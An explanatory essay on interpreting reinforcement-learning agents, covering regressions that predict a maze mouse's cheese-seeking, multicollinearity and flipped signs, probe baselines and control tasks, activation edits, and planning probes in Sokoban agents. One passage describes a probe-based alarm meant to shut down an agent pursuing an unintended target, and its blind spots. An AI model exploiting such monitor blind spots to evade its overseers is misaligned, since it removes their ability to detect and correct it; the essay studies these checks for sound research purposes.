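Six features beat the baseline, all with negative coefficients. Regressions on the other five did worse than the baseline, even though a regression can ignore its input and predict "cheese" every time. They must have predicted "no cheese" for some mazes and been wrong more often than right. The regression on the worst feature got about 31 fewer mazes right than the baseline, out of 5,239.

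The weakest feature above the 71.4% baseline scores 73.2%, a gap of 1.8 points. On a single split, that gap would be weak evidence, because a 20% test split contains 1,048 mazes and the standard error of the baseline's accuracy is √(0.714 × 0.286/1,048), or 1.4 points. Averaging over 1,000 splits removes the variation due to how the mazes were divided, but it adds no new mazes. The average covers about a million predictions, around 200 for each maze. For the full set of 5,239 mazes, the standard error is 0.6 points.

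McNemar's test is fairer, since it counts only the mazes where the regression predicts "no cheese". A gap of 1.8 points is 94 mazes. The published figures don't include the number of "no cheese" predictions, so the test can only be a rough guide here. If there were 1,000, then 547 were right and 453 were wrong, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 0.3% of the time. On a single test split, the same proportions would give about 109 right and 91 wrong, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than a fifth of the time. The feature probably does predict something, and the better evidence is that the team found much the same ranking in a second batch of 10,000 runs.

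The straight-line distance from cheese to corner, at the top of the table, clearly helps predict the agent's choice, gaining about six points over the baseline. With a useless feature, the regression would predict "cheese" almost every time and score about the same as the baseline, so even the best of 11 useless features would gain almost nothing.

### When the signs flip

The team then fit one L1-penalized regression on all six successful features and averaged over 2,000 splits. Accuracy rose to 84.1%, but some coefficients changed sign.

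| Feature | Coefficient with all six | Variance inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.522 | 108.0 |
| Cheese to top-right 5 × 5 area, straight line | +0.282 | 107.5 |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | +1.142 | 7.9 |
| Cheese to top-right 5 × 5 area, steps | −0.003 | 8.0 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −1.200 | 5.4 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.523 | 5.2 |

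(The paper prints the last coefficient as +0.523. This must be a lost minus sign, since the paper lists the feature among those whose sign never changed.)

A longer walk from cheese to corner goes with fewer successes when considered alone, but with more successes in the joint regression. Such reversals are common when features are strongly correlated, a condition called multicollinearity. Suppose, for example, that the log-odds of success are exactly 2 − a, where a is some distance. A researcher can't measure a, but can measure p = a + e and q = a + 2e, where e is a disturbance unrelated to a. Since a = 2p − q, the best regression is 2 − 2p + q. The coefficient of q is positive, even though larger values of q go with failure when q is the only feature considered.

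The variance inflation factor measures how far each feature overlaps with the others. If the other features can predict a share R² of its variance, the factor is

VIF = 1/(1 − R²).

A factor of 108 means that the other five features predict 99% of the feature's variance. This much overlap is expected, because one feature is the distance to a corner and another is the distance to the area around that corner. In an ordinary linear regression, the overlap makes the coefficient's standard error about ten times (√108) as large as it would be without overlap. Mini and colleagues treat a factor above 4 as a warning, and all six features exceed it.

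Dan Braun, a reader of the blog post, had raised this problem about the coefficient of +1.326. Turner and colleagues had expected it to be negative, because a fork far from the top-right area looks less like the places where the mouse found cheese in training. They wrote that they were confused. Braun replied that with correlated features, "Even the sign may be misleading." He suggested plotting the correlations and checking whether the coefficients stayed stable, for instance on a different dataset.

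The team kept only features that predict success on their own and whose sign doesn't flip when other features are included. Three qualified: the straight-line distance from cheese to corner, and both distances from decision square to cheese. In the paper, none of these changed sign over the 2,000 splits or in 200 regressions on random subsets of the features. The reply to Braun, however, mentions a few flips for the distance from cheese to corner, which would be natural whenever the feature nearly identical to it was in the same subset. With only these three features, the inflation factors fall to 1.05 for the distance from cheese to corner and about 4.65 for the other two, which have a correlation of 0.886 with each other. The team dropped the feature with the puzzling sign as a statistical artefact, and Braun found the analysis reassuring.

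### A flipped sign can still mean something

Stable signs are good evidence that a coefficient isn't noise. But the rule can also discard features that matter, and the geometry of the maze suggests that it did so here.

The mazes have no loops, so any route from the cheese to the corner has to pass through the decision square. Therefore

steps from cheese to corner = steps from cheese to decision square + steps from decision square to corner.

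Once a regression includes the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the walking distance from the cheese to the corner adds only the number of steps from the decision square to the corner. Its positive coefficient then means that if two decision squares are equally far from the cheese, the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese at the one farther from the corner.

Another reader of the blog post proposed the same explanation for the +1.326. If a long walk to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, a long walk to the corner should also make it less likely to go to the corner. The feature could still have a negative sign in a regression on its own, because when the fork is far from the corner, the cheese often is too, and the mouse tends to ignore cheese that is far from the corner. On this account, the sign in the joint regression is informative and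 the sign in the single-feature regression is misleading.

The accuracies fit this explanation. When the team added the number of steps from the cheese to the corner to the three kept features, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, and the coefficient for steps was +1.099. They then added the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 area. Accuracy rose to 84.5%, the coefficient for this distance was +1.239, and the coefficient for steps fell to +0.038. One would expect this if both features measured how far the mouse still had to go to the corner.

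Yet the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 area scored lowest in the single-feature test, at 70.8%. Discarding every feature that fails to beat the baseline on its own would exclude this one, and with it the best regression the team reported. It is safer to judge a feature by how much it improves predictions on held-out data when added to the others, as Grietzer did for the blog post.

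Mini and colleagues instead take the flipped signs as further evidence that the extra features don't represent meaningful influences on the mouse. The regressions can't rule this out. A member of the team plotted how often the mouse found the cheese against the cheese's position relative to the corner, and the relationship was clearly non-linear. A logistic regression assumes that each extra square of distance changes the log-odds by the same amount, so adding another distance can improve the fit just by helping the model approximate the non-linear relationship.

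The dispute doesn't affect prediction. The network sees the whole maze, so its activations could easily carry information about these distances. A probe that correctly predicted the outcome in 80% of these mazes would beat the majority-class baseline by almost nine points but still do worse than a prediction from three numbers measured from the maze. It would have to beat that prediction's accuracy, about 84.5%, to show that the activations hold information beyond those three numbers. Even someone who knew the network's move probabilities exactly would get some mazes wrong, because the network samples its moves at random and the team recorded only one run per maze.

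### Dropping one feature at a time

To find out which of the three kept features the regression needs, the team removed each in turn.

| Features in the regression | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% | |
| Without cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% | −6.5 |
| Without decision square to cheese, steps | 81.9% | −0.5 |
| Without decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% | −0.7 |

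Removing the distance from cheese to corner eliminates more than half of the gain in accuracy over the baseline. Removing either of the two distances from the mouse to the cheese barely changes accuracy, but removing both, which leaves only the distance from cheese to corner, lowers it by 5.1 points to 77.3%. The two distances to the cheese are so similar that either can replace the other. A drop test measures what a feature adds to the features still present, so two near-duplicates can both seem unimportant.

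The team was most interested in the straight-line distance to the cheese. The mouse can't walk through walls, so if the agent were only trying to reach the cheese quickly, only the number of steps should affect its choice. If straight-line distance still matters when the number of steps is the same, the network responds to cheese that is close in a straight line, even when the path to it is long. The team reported this as one of the main findings in its blog post.

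The evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese helps predict the agent's choice is thin. A loss of 0.7 points in accuracy is about 37 mazes in 5,239. When the team repeated the analysis on the second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping this feature from the three did not reduce accuracy. They also fitted the three features to 13 of the 15 networks, those with n = 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for steps to the cheese and for the distance from cheese to corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

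A month after the blog post, Turner wrote that he would no longer make the effect of visual closeness to the cheese a headline result. The main text of the paper, published later that year, has the stronger claim that visual closeness activates the network's pursuit of the cheese, but the paper's appendix is about as cautious as Turner was and is the better guide.

### Editing the maze

Regressions on random mazes can't show whether a feature influences the mouse or is only correlated with something that does. To test this more directly, the researchers built their own mazes, moving walls to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese. The paper shows one such pair of mazes, in which the change is large.

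These tests measured the probability of the first move towards the cheese, regardless of whether the mouse got there. This avoids a problem in the regressions. Since the network picks its moves at random, a longer path gives it more chances to stray. If each step had a 2% chance of taking the mouse permanently off course, a mouse that had firmly chosen the cheese would reach it 90% of the time from five steps away but only 67% of the time from 20. A longer path would then predict failure even if distance had no effect on the choice.

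The blog post shows the effect of the distance from cheese to corner with two mazes. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese on its way to the top right. In the other, the cheese is farther from the corner, and the mouse doesn't make a two-square detour to get it. The pair illustrates the effect well, but the researchers picked the mazes by hand, and the mazes may differ in other ways. The researchers describe their experience with edits as extensive but not rigorous.

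The straight-line distance to the cheese is hard to change without changing anything else, and the team's few attempts gave mixed results. So the edits support an effect of path length, give some support to an effect of the cheese's distance from the corner, and leave open whether straight-line distance has an effect. Nobody in the exchange edited mazes to test the disputed feature, although it looks simple to lengthen the path from the fork to the corner, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the mouse turns to the cheese more often.

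### One goal or several

Mini and colleagues interpret the results with shard theory, the idea that training gives an agent several partial goals ("shards"), each of which has more influence in situations like those where it earned reward. In training, the mouse always found the cheese nearby and close to the top right. On this view, it learned two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top right, and the cheese goal is strongest when the cheese is again nearby and close to the top right. The team concludes that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it follows.

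The rival they had in mind is an agent with fixed preferences. Suppose the cheese is worth C to the mouse and the corner K, each step of delay multiplies the value by γ (a number below 1), and the log-odds of choosing the cheese equal the difference between the logarithms of the two discounted values. Then

log-odds of cheese = ln(C/K) + (steps to corner − steps to cheese) × ln(1/γ).

This simple agent matches the real one in two ways. It is less likely to choose the cheese when the cheese is many steps away, and more likely to choose it when the corner is many steps away, which again gives the flipped sign. However, it doesn't use straight-line distances. The four-feature regression that reached 84.1% already included the steps to the cheese and, through the sum above, the steps to the corner. If the real agent worked like the simple one, the coefficient for the straight-line distance from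 cheese to corner should have been near zero. It was −2.181, the largest of the four in magnitude.

That is a real problem for fixed preferences of this kind, and it doesn't depend on the weak evidence about visual closeness. But it doesn't rule out every account with a single objective. The researchers suggest an agent that gains value on every turn for being near the top right, gets a bonus for standing on the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would take cheese close to the corner and skip cheese far from it. The researchers doubt this account would predict the mouse's behaviour in detail, but they didn't test it.

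An accuracy of 82.4% shows that the outcome depends on the maze, but not that the mouse has several goals. A mouse that pursued only the cheese, but was bad at finding it when it was far away, would also succeed or fail predictably. The regression's labels don't distinguish these cases, because they record only whether the mouse got the cheese, and some of the failures are runs that ended at neither the cheese nor the top right. The videos are better evidence of several goals, since they show the mouse walking competently past the cheese to the top right.

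Some readers thought the results reflected the training more than agents in general. One argued that the statistics are interesting only while the mouse often misses the cheese, and that a slightly better training process would remove the pattern. He expected the network to find the cheese nearly always if, during training, it had also appeared in the bottom-right corner or on 25 squares scattered over the maze. He expected the same of a stronger learning method such as DreamerV3, which trains its agent with a learned model of the environment, and he put even odds on that agent getting the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes.

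Turner expected the pattern to survive many small changes to the training. He said the network was large enough for its task, since a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 area sometimes went up and to the right instead of to the cheese. He agreed that 25 scattered squares might produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker and said he would be somewhat surprised if DreamerV3 passed 90%, but the exchange ended without an experiment.

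Later environments make this kind of question easier to study. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a rebuilt version of the task, called "Cheese in the Corner". Its level generator puts the cheese in a random place with a chosen probability and in the top-left corner otherwise, so a researcher can vary how often going to the corner fails to reach the cheese. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, sometimes with a second object that earns no reward. The training leaves open whether the agent has learned to seek red things, crosses or only red crosses, so a regression on distances alone would not be enough to predict its choice.

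## The same maze network read from inside

The regressions on maze distances used nothing from inside the network. In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose (2023) trained linear probes on the activations of two networks from the same family of 15. These probes predict where the cheese is, not whether the mouse will reach it, so their scores aren't comparable with the 84.5% from the best regression on distances. They test the more basic question of whether a network that seeks cheese keeps the cheese's location in a form that a linear probe can read.

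Colognese and Jose reasoned that if the mouse walks to the cheese without backtracking, it must take the correct branch at every fork, so the network needs the cheese's location well before the mouse arrives. They had no method for finding the part of the network that chooses actions, so they assumed it lies in the middle and later layers, since the early layers have to process the picture first.

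### Full-image and convolutional probes

They compared three networks of the same design. The cheese-seeking network had trained with cheese in the top-right 15 × 15 area, and it finds cheese fairly consistently in mazes of up to 25 × 25 squares. The corner-seeking network had trained with cheese only in the top-right square and ignores it elsewhere. The random network had random weights and no training. (Neither trained network is the one that Mini and colleagues studied, which had trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 area.)

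Each convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Colognese and Jose used code by MacDiarmid, whose *CircRL* (2023) is a library for probing agents of this kind. The code offers two types of linear probe.

A full-image probe treats a whole maze as one data point. It predicts a coordinate, such as the cheese's column, using a separate weight for each activation in the chosen channels. A convolutional probe treats each pixel of the grid as a data point. It predicts whether the cheese is at that pixel from the value of every channel there, using the same weights across the grid. For the layer with 128 channels, 1,500 mazes (the usual number in the study) give the following.

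| | Full-image probe | Convolutional probe |
|---|---|---|
| Data points | 1,500 | 384,000 |
| Weights | up to 32,768 | 128 |
| Prediction | a coordinate | yes or no |
| Score | R² | accuracy |

The R² score compares the probe with always guessing the average coordinate:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of the average).

This is the share of errors removed, measured with squared distances instead of right and wrong answers. It equals 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average, and it can be negative on test mazes. A probe with a high R² may still place the cheese in the wrong corridor. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 25 columns, an R² of 0.9 means a typical error of 2.3 squares. Colognese and Jose wrote that they hadn't spent much time on the full-image results, and their conclusions rest on the convolutional probes.

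### Cheese, mouse and red gem

They predicted that probes would find the cheese's location more easily in the later layers of the cheese-seeking network than in the later layers of the other two networks, which don't need that information. The prediction held, and the same difference appeared in the middle layers. The post plots the scores by layer but gives no figures for the gaps.

In a second experiment, they put a red gem in each maze along with the cheese, both in random places. They expected the cheese-seeking network to keep the locations of the cheese and the mouse but not the gem's, which has no bearing on the route. The plots again matched their expectation. In the later layers, the gem's score was low and about the same as in the random network.

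Probes find the mouse easily in the later layers, even though it is harder to detect in the input picture than the gem or the cheese. So although the gem is harder than the cheese to detect in the input, that may not explain its low score in the later layers. A bigger problem is that these networks' training mazes contained no gems. The low score may mean only that their filters don't respond to an unfamiliar object, not that the networks discard information they don't need. The corner-seeking network is a cleaner comparison, because every maze it trained on had cheese in the same place, so it didn't need to detect the cheese.

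Colognese and Jose turned the second experiment into a crude alarm that uses probes trained for the cheese and the gem, and shuts the model down if the gem scores higher. They acknowledge that the overseer needs a list of possible targets in advance, and that the alarm can't distinguish an agent that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both need to represent its location. The alarm would also miss the corner-seeking network, because probes could find the top-right location in every model tested.

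### What a score of 0.5 means

Convolutional probes on the random network score above the 0.5 baseline given in the post. Colognese and Jose attribute this to convolutions transforming the picture patch by patch, which largely preserves where things are. A random filter responds differently to yellow cheese and a brown wall, so a weighted sum of many random channels can partly separate the two. The network also has residual connections, which carry the picture forward by adding a block's input to its output. The scores jump at exactly the layers where this addition happens.

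A baseline of 0.5 makes sense only if half of the data points contain the cheese, or if the score is balanced accuracy. Otherwise, if the cheese occupies one pixel of a 16 × 16 grid, a probe that always answers "no" is right on 255 of 256 pixels, or 99.6% of the time. On an 8 × 8 grid, the same probe would be right 98.4% of the time, so the baseline would change between layers. The post doesn't describe how the classes were balanced. Balancing is standard advice, and Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on interpretability methods recommends it to keep probes from learning spurious correlations.

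Balanced classes don't guarantee that 0.5 is what a probe would score with no information about the cheese. Suppose the "no" pixels come from random places in the picture. The cheese always lies on an open square, while many random squares are walls. In a full-size maze the generator leaves 169 squares open and connects them without loops through 168 more, so 337 of the 625 squares are open. A probe that detects only open squares would say "yes" to every cheese and to 54% of the other squares, for a balanced accuracy of 73%. A 13 × 13 maze has 97 open squares, and the rest of the picture is wall, so the same probe would reach 92%. (The 16 × 16 grid is coarser than the maze, which would blur the difference somewhat.)

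A high balanced score also doesn't mean that the probe can locate the cheese. Cheese pixels are rare, as tornadoes were in Finley's forecasts, so a probe that is right on 95% of cheese pixels and 95% of empty ones will flag about 13 empty pixels in every maze along with the cheese.

The random network is a better baseline because it shares all of these quirks. It receives the same pictures, and its probe has the same form and mixture of classes, so whatever the probe gains from corridors and walls alone should appear in its score too. A higher score in the cheese-seeking network then reflects something that training changed, but not necessarily information about cheese. Training teaches a network to navigate, so it may preserve the corridors in later layers better than random weights do, and this alone would raise the score. The corner-seeking network also learned to navigate, so the comparison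 needs it as well as the random network. Colognese and Jose used a single random network, and a few more would have shown how much the score varies with the random weights. They describe the experiments as an initial exploration, not a rigorous analysis.

### Usable information

The post first described probe scores as a proxy for mutual information, the number of bits by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the cheese's location. A reader objected that this was definitely wrong, and Colognese and Jose added the correction to the post. The network computes its activations from the picture, so they can't contain any information about the maze that the picture lacks. If C is the cheese's location, X the picture and A the activations at any layer, then

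I(C; A) ≤ I(C; X).

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. In a full-size maze with the cheese equally likely to be on any of 337 open squares, the picture contains all log₂ 337 = 8.4 bits of information about its location. Training can't raise any layer above 8.4 bits, and a random network may preserve nearly all of them. So mutual information can't explain why probes struggle to find the mouse in the picture but find it easily in later layers.

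What can increase is usable information, the part that a given kind of predictor is able to extract. For linear probes one can define it as

usable information = (log loss of the best constant forecast) − (log loss of the best linear probe).

The information a linear probe can extract may grow from layer to layer, unlike mutual information. In the corridor example, a and g determine the distance |a − g|, but a linear probe can't extract it until some layer computes it. The correction therefore changes the interpretation of the experimental results but not the results themselves. The cheese-seeking network has information about the cheese in a more accessible form than the random network does, but it doesn't have more of it.

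Whether information counts as "accessible" also depends on the probe. The post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that a positive result from a more expressive probe is weaker evidence about the model and stronger evidence about the probe. Bau Lab advises that when a flexible probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the information is probably present but not in a simple form, and the model may not use it the way the probe does.

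### Control tasks

The random network tests how much of a score comes from the architecture. A control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 for probes on language models, tests how much comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. The researcher keeps the trained network's activations and replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. To check a probe for parts of speech, for example, one assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and uses that label wherever the word occurs. Nothing in the network's training could have prepared it for these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Then

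selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 90% on the control task, its selectivity would be 5 points, and the 95% would be little evidence of how the network organises parts of speech.

Colognese and Jose didn't run a control task, but one is easy to design for the maze. An experimenter could randomly pair every square with another, keep the pairings fixed, and train the probe to report the partner of the cheese's square.

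A convolutional probe applies the same weights to each pixel separately. The activations at the partner square contain little information about cheese somewhere else, so this probe should score close to 50% on the control task, and nearly all of its gain on the real task should count as selectivity. A full-image probe has a separate weight for each position. If some channel is zero everywhere except at the cheese, the probe can learn an arbitrary value for each position, and it will do well on the control task for every square that occurred in training. Its selectivity could be low even though the channel clearly marks the cheese. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, so a low value doesn't prove that the network lacks the information.

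### Editing the cheese channels

None of these baselines shows that the network uses the location. Mini and colleagues tested this by changing activations in their own network, the one with the 5 × 5 training area. Of the 128 channels halfway through the network, they identified 11 by eye whose positive activations track the cheese's location.

They then ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of those 11 channels into its run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying them should change the network's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, copying changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

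The baseline here is 11%, which is how often the copy changes the action for reasons unrelated to where the cheese is. The channels therefore seem to carry a little other information as well. The 40% is 29 points above that baseline, far too large a gap to be chance in 200 mazes. The highest rate to expect is below 100%, because moving the real cheese would often leave the action unchanged, either because the new spot lies down the same branch or because it is too far from the top right to attract the mouse.

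A simpler edit changes a single number. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from 13 × 13 mazes, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to it,

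(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695.

These are probabilities per step, not success rates for reaching the target. If the mouse makes the right move with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps, it completes the path without deviating only 1.3% of the time, though it may still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn. The average also combines very different results across squares, since the edit works much better for targets near the route to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has cheese-tracking circuits besides the 11 channels.

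They could also change how strongly the top right attracted the mouse, which Colognese and Jose's probes had been unable to single out as a goal. They compared activations for two versions of a maze, one of which extends higher at the top right. Adding the difference to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. They also computed a similar "cheese vector", the difference between activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it greatly reduced cheese-seeking across 100 mazes, while adding it did nothing.

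One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese when it could simply encode where the cheese is. The edits don't distinguish the two, because if the goal is fixed in the weights, as in the thermostat example, a false location will redirect the agent just as a new goal would. The edits do show that the network acts on the location in these channels, which can't be established from a probe score.

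### Where the mouse goes wrong

The mouse controlled by Mini and colleagues' network often doesn't go to cheese that is far from the top right. The same happens with copied and edited cheese signals, so the cheese's location seems to reach the middle of the network even when the mouse doesn't act on it. A location probe could then score just as well on failed runs as on successful ones, in which case it wouldn't help predict the outcome.

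In 2023, another researcher looked for the cause in the network's last convolutional layer, using two mazes that differ by a single wall. The path to the cheese leads up in the first maze and right in the second. The total activation of channel 121 was 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second, and it also tended to be high in other mazes where the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for going right. The researcher then collected mazes in which the mouse stood at the decision square and channel 73's total activation was above 30.

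| Where the cheese is | Cheese lies to the right | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Top-right 5 × 5 area, as in training | 98% | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 33% | 98% |

In mazes like those in training, a probe for the direction of the cheese could rely on this channel and be right 98% of the time when the channel is this active. In other mazes it would be right a third of the time. Holding out test mazes wouldn't reveal the problem if they came from the same generator as the training mazes. As a predictor of the mouse's own next move, the channel remains 98% accurate. It apparently encodes where the mouse will go, and in the training mazes this was almost always towards the cheese. (The researcher warns that the decision square is usually closer to the cheese and the corner in the training-like mazes, which may exaggerate the contrast.)

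To test whether the "up" channel influences the mouse, the researcher set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up rarely helps. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before the change. In 15.7% of the mazes only the edited network found it, and in 3.5% only the original did. By McNemar's test, a split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance. The published shares add up to only 98%, but even if the other 20 mazes all favoured the original, the split would be 157 to 55. The result is evidence that the channel pushes the mouse up, but because the mazes were chosen to make the channel harmful, it doesn't show that the edit would help in mazes generally.

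### An agent with several targets

In 2026, another study examined a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, trained on a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four targets, at different strengths, rather than each target having its own dedicated set like the 11 cheese channels. When the researcher swapped the object at the end of a T-shaped maze and changed nothing else, the channels' average activations rose and fell together over the episode, with correlations of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth, but at a different level for each object.

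A linear probe can still read this, because a weighted sum can easily detect a difference in level. Probes identified the current target with 96.6% accuracy in the second layer and 99.3% in the third. Probes for the direction of travel were most accurate near the end of the network, at 67.3%. Guessing would give 25% if the four directions were equally common.

The 99.3% accuracy should be compared with a harder baseline than guessing. The keys still in the picture already reveal which one comes next, so even a probe on a random network might score well above chance. Because the order is fixed, the target also correlates with the stage of the game, and a probe for "green key" may be detecting that the agent has collected one key. Bau Lab advises controlling for variables that correlate with the label, which the T-shaped maze does better than ordinary play.

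The first layer has the opposite problem. A probe on the whole layer identified the target only 20% of the time, yet the researcher found single channels there that detected particular keys with over 90% accuracy. A linear probe on the full layer could match any one of these detectors by giving the other channels a weight of zero. So the probe probably scored low because it overfit to a very large number of activations, not because a linear probe can't read the information.

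Edits to the activations support the idea that strength matters. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, the agent normally went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time, though it could still navigate. The researcher cautions that such shifts may produce activations unlike any in normal play, and so may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one it normally uses.

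A gentler edit, which keeps activations well within their normal range, gives better evidence. Strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they fade towards zero as it collects each object. Setting them to zero in three arms of the cross sent the agent into the remaining arm every time. It still avoided the edited arms when the objects were shuffled. The edit therefore changed where the agent went regardless of which object was the target, although the probes had decoded the target almost perfectly from the same layer.

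## Probes for plans and expected reward in Sokoban agents

Researchers probed the maze networks for targets, but not for the route the agent would take to reach them. Two research groups have probed for routes in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares on an 8 × 8 board with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

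Both groups studied the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional layers with memory, and each layer keeps a grid of activations in the shape of the board. The three layers run in sequence three times before every move (each run is a "tick"), and their memory carries over to the next move. The agent learns from reward alone, with no simulator of the game and no built-in search procedure, so any planning it does must be learned.

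Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC agent that solves 97.3% of new levels. On those levels, a probe for the outcome could be at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than always predicting success. They probed for the agent's plan instead, and took the labels from what the agent went on to do, whether or not it solved the level.

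### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues gave every square two labels at every step. The agent direction is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square. The box direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. For example, if the agent is about to push a box two squares right and then one square down, the box direction is "right" for the first two squares the box leaves and "down" for the third. It is "never" for squares that no box will leave again.

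The smallest probe predicts a square's label from the 32 activations at that square in one layer. It has one weight per activation for each of the five labels, or 160 in all. A larger version also uses the activations at the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. The training data came from 3,000 episodes with 106,600 steps, and the test data from 1,000 episodes with 25,700 steps on a separate set of levels.

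Most squares have the label "never", which makes accuracy a poor measure. Suppose that out of 100 squares, 92 have the label "never" and each of the four directions has two. A rule that always predicts "never" is right on 92 squares. A probe that finds all eight pushes but also predicts two false pushes in each direction is right on 92 squares too, even though it has found the whole plan and the rule has found none of it.

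The F1 score measures success on one label at a time:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of squares that correctly receive the label, FP the number that wrongly receive it, and FN the number that should have but didn't. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare direction counts as much as "never".

| | Always "never" | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
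| F1 for "never" | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| F1 for each direction | 0 | 0.67 |
| Macro F1 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

Unlike AUROC, macro F1 has no fixed chance level. The constant rule's score of 0.19 depends on the number of labels and how common each one is, so a macro F1 score needs a baseline for comparison.

### The plan in the activations and on the board

As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained probes of the same form on the raw observation, which describes each square with seven numbers (wall, box, target and so on). The figures below are averages of the F1 scores they published for the five labels.

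| Macro F1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent direction, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent direction, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box direction, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box direction, 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The difference between the raw board and layer 2 would look much smaller in accuracy than in macro F1. If the four directions are about equally common, the published precision and recall imply that about 90% of squares have the box direction "never". The one-square probe would then be right about 91% of the time on the raw board and about 99% of the time on layer 2, a difference of eight points. The corresponding macro F1 scores are 0.25 and 0.93.

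Reading the neighbouring squares roughly doubles the baseline's score but adds little to the score from activations. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores the plan for each square at that square.

The raw-board baseline answers a narrow question, which is whether a linear probe could work out the plan from the same patch of the board by itself. It can't. But the comparison is lopsided, because the baseline sees one square or nine, while the activations at a single square can draw on the whole board. An untrained DRC would be a harder baseline, for the same reason as in the maze experiments. The nearest thing in the paper is a set of probes on 50 versions of the agent saved early in training, whose scores rose quickly. That evidence is hard to interpret, since each version supplied its own labels and a beginner's erratic play is difficult to predict from anything. (A probe can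 also build part of a plan by itself if it predicts one step from the last. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this by decoding the whole plan at once.)

In another experiment, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation before the agent's first move. The probes' macro F1 rose over those ticks. Since the board didn't change, the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

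### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these activations, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent takes the short route without intervention. They added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the activations on the short route's squares, and the vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

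| | Agent's own route, probe | Agent's own route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 56.2% success rate for the box's route in layer 1 has to be compared with that of random vectors, which achieve more than half of it. For the agent's own route, the standard deviation across five sets of random vectors was 33 to 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked often and others hardly at all. Perhaps almost any large disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. The 200 levels of each type are 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

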